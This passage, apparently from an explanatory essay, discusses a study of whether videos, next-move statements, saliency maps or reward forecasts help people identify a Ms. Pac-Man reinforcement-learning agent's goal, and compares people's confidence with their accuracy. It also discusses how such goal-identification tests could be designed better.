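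The next move alone is weak evidence of an agent's goal. In nine of the 20 positions, agents with different goals had the same best move. The 46 right answers for "survive" are also weaker evidence than they seem that people recognised that goal, because people chose it 144 times in all, including 41 times when the agent was after dots. Towers suggests that people prefer to believe an agent wants something reasonable. Asking another group to guess from the screenshots alone would show whether people favour "survive" even without a description of the move.

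### Why the saliency map misled people

When people saw the saliency map, their most common answer was wrong for each of the four goals. Three of these margins are small enough to be chance, but the result for the agent whose goal was to lose a life is harder to attribute to chance. People answered 37 times that its goal was to eat dots and only 16 times that it was to lose a life.

Towers and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between what people consider important and what neural networks respond to. If people expect an agent with a certain goal to respond to the ghosts, but its network responds mainly to something else, they will keep choosing the wrong goal.

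Even a perfectly faithful saliency map would show only that a ghost matters to the agent's choice, not whether the agent's goal is to catch the ghost, escape from it or be eaten by it. One participant couldn't tell whether the highlighted areas were places to escape to or things the agent was interested in.

The same method has helped people solve chess puzzles. In a study that Towers describes, 40 chess players solved 72% of puzzles when the map highlighted the important pieces and 57% without it. Learning where to look helps in a chess puzzle because everyone already knows the goal, whereas the Ms. Pac-Man participants had to work out the goal itself.

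### Confidence and accuracy

Participants rated their confidence after every answer. After each set of four questions, they also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Confident answers (of 400) | Right when confident | Right when unconfident | Average rating for understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 271 | 57% | 38% | 3.56 |
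| Next move | 220 | 28% | 33% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 188 | 24% | 18% | 3.23 |
| Reward forecast | 180 | 37% | 35% | 3.01 |

People's confidence was somewhat related to their accuracy when the explanation was the video, but not when it was the next move. Even with the next move, they were confident in more than half of their answers. They probably found "move right" easy to understand as a sentence and mistook that for understanding the agent.

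The forecast, by contrast, came second for accuracy but last on every rating, including ease of use. The 32 people who said they had understood little or nothing from it were right 42% of the time, compared with 32% for the 40 who said they had mostly or completely understood it. These groups are small, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that people who felt they understood the forecast were right more often.

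Experience with the game didn't help either. People who knew it well were right 34.6% of the time, compared with 35.6% for those who had played it once or twice. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct, so they had no chance to notice that they were overconfident. They were about as accurate at the end of the survey as at the start.

An earlier Pac-Man study had a similar result. For *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained three agents that valued dots, pills and ghosts differently, then asked people which two things mattered most to each agent. Towers reports that participants' average scores ranged from 0.8 to 1.65 out of 3 depending on the explanation, but their satisfaction didn't differ significantly.

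If Towers and colleagues had collected only ratings, they would have concluded that naming the next move was nearly as good as showing a video and that the forecast was the worst of the four. Any study that measures only satisfaction has this problem. Winikoff's full explanations, for example, made people less sure that a robot had acted correctly, but may still have taught them more about the robot. The Ms. Pac-Man study didn't measure trust, so it is weaker evidence about trust ratings. Still, someone who is confident about the wrong goal is likely to trust the agent with the wrong things.

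Ratings are sometimes right, as with the video, which came first for both ratings and accuracy. In the earlier survey, 26 students had also rated it above two other saliency maps, by an average of 3.5 to 2.5. But it took a test with right answers to show that the higher-rated explanation was also the more useful one. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend collecting both ratings and accuracy. Ratings help to predict whether people will adopt an explanation, and comparing confidence with accuracy shows whether it is likely to mislead them.

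### Was it the future that helped?

The video and the forecast both cover many steps, while the other two explanations cover only the next action. There is only weak evidence that people recognise goals better when an explanation covers many steps, although this would make sense because a goal is a future outcome.

Without the agent that wanted to lose a life, the forecast has no advantage over the next move, with 89 right answers out of 299 for the forecast and 89 out of 300 for the next move. That leaves the video, which also differed from the other explanations in medium and in how much it showed. A clip contains dozens of positions and moves, while the others were a single picture or a short sentence.

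The video shows what the agent did in the past, so it isn't really a forecast either, and viewers are left to assume that the agent would do the same again. People who recognised a goal from the video were inferring it from behaviour, as StarCraft commentators do. The clip gave them evidence about the agent's goal, but it didn't explain why the agent chose a particular move in the screenshot.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by changing one thing at a time. One group would watch the five seconds before the stored position, and another the five seconds after it. Both would see the same agent in the same medium for the same length of time, so any difference between their answers would come from the direction in time. A third group would read a list of the events in the second clip, such as dots eaten and ghosts avoided, which would test the medium. A fourth would watch only the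 first half-second of the second clip, which would test the amount shown.

A fifth group should watch a random clip of the agent. Each agent has the same goal throughout the game, so a random clip might work as well as one from a similar position. If so, people can learn the goal by watching the agent play, and matching the clip to the screenshot adds nothing.

The forecast also needs a fairer test without the minus sign, such as one that rewards the fourth agent with a single +1 when it loses a life. The agent would still hurry, because later rewards count for less, but people would have to use the timing of the rewards to recognise its goal.

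### Goals, subgoals and next actions

Gyevnar and Towers compare goal identification with other tests, using the example of a small invented world where a soldier protects a farmer from skeletons. People could be asked to predict the soldier's next action (moving north), its subgoal (crossing the nearest bridge) or its goal (keeping the farmer safe).

Action prediction is the easiest of these to set up, because researchers only have to run the agent and see what it does. It works in almost any game, but people may guess well without understanding much. An agent may also take thousands of actions, and someone who can predict them one at a time may still not know the agent's goal.

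An explanation can help people predict an agent's next action without helping them identify its goal. A sentence naming Ms. Pac-Man's next move would make predicting that move trivial, yet people who read such a sentence were barely better than chance at picking her goal. Madumal and colleagues' causal answers helped people predict a StarCraft agent's next action, but that doesn't show that people could distinguish the agent's goal from another one.

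Researchers also can't use action prediction to test an explanation that includes the next action, or goal identification to test one that states the goal. An agent that truthfully stated its goal would get a perfect score if people believed it, but the test would measure only whether they had read and believed the statement.

Goal identification takes more work, because researchers have to design several rewards and train an agent on each. The answer key can also be wrong, because an agent can learn to pursue something other than its reward, as the CoinRun agent did. A participant who noticed this would have a correct answer marked wrong. Researchers could reduce the risk by scoring every agent on all four rewards and checking that each does best on the reward it was trained on.

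Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true subgoal, so explanations of subgoals can't be checked against even an imperfect answer key. They suggest that researchers may have to label suitable moments by hand. If Ms. Pac-Man turns left, eats three dots and reaches a pill, the subgoal could be the dots, the pill or getting away from a ghost. The reward doesn't show which, because all three could serve the same final goal.

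A program can pick out subgoals, but only after someone has defined what counts as one. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, group positions that the agent is likely to move between, then look for places that many of its likely routes out of a group pass through. In a maze of four rooms, this finds the doors, which seem like the right subgoals because the agent has to use a door to get to the next room. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent could pass through the same junction repeatedly only because the corridors meet there, so the method could pick out a junction that the agent isn't trying to reach.

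Identifying a goal from a list is also easier than identifying one in practice. With only four options, people can find the answer by elimination, as many did with the minus sign. The list also includes goals they might never have considered. Few people who saw an agent run into a ghost would guess on their own that it was trying to lose a life, and most would probably call it a bad player. A developer with a faulty agent has no such list, or has one that leaves out the real goal, like the list that omitted the Overcooked cook's apparent goal of keeping the counter clear.

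An open question would be closer to that situation, but someone would then have to judge whether "it's avoiding danger" counts as "survive". A compromise would be to let people reject every goal on the list. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) did something like this in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They asked which of two goals an agent put first, with "neither" as a third answer. According to Towers, people given the best explanation were right about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Towers and colleagues could add "none of these" to their four goals and include a fifth agent for which that is the right answer.
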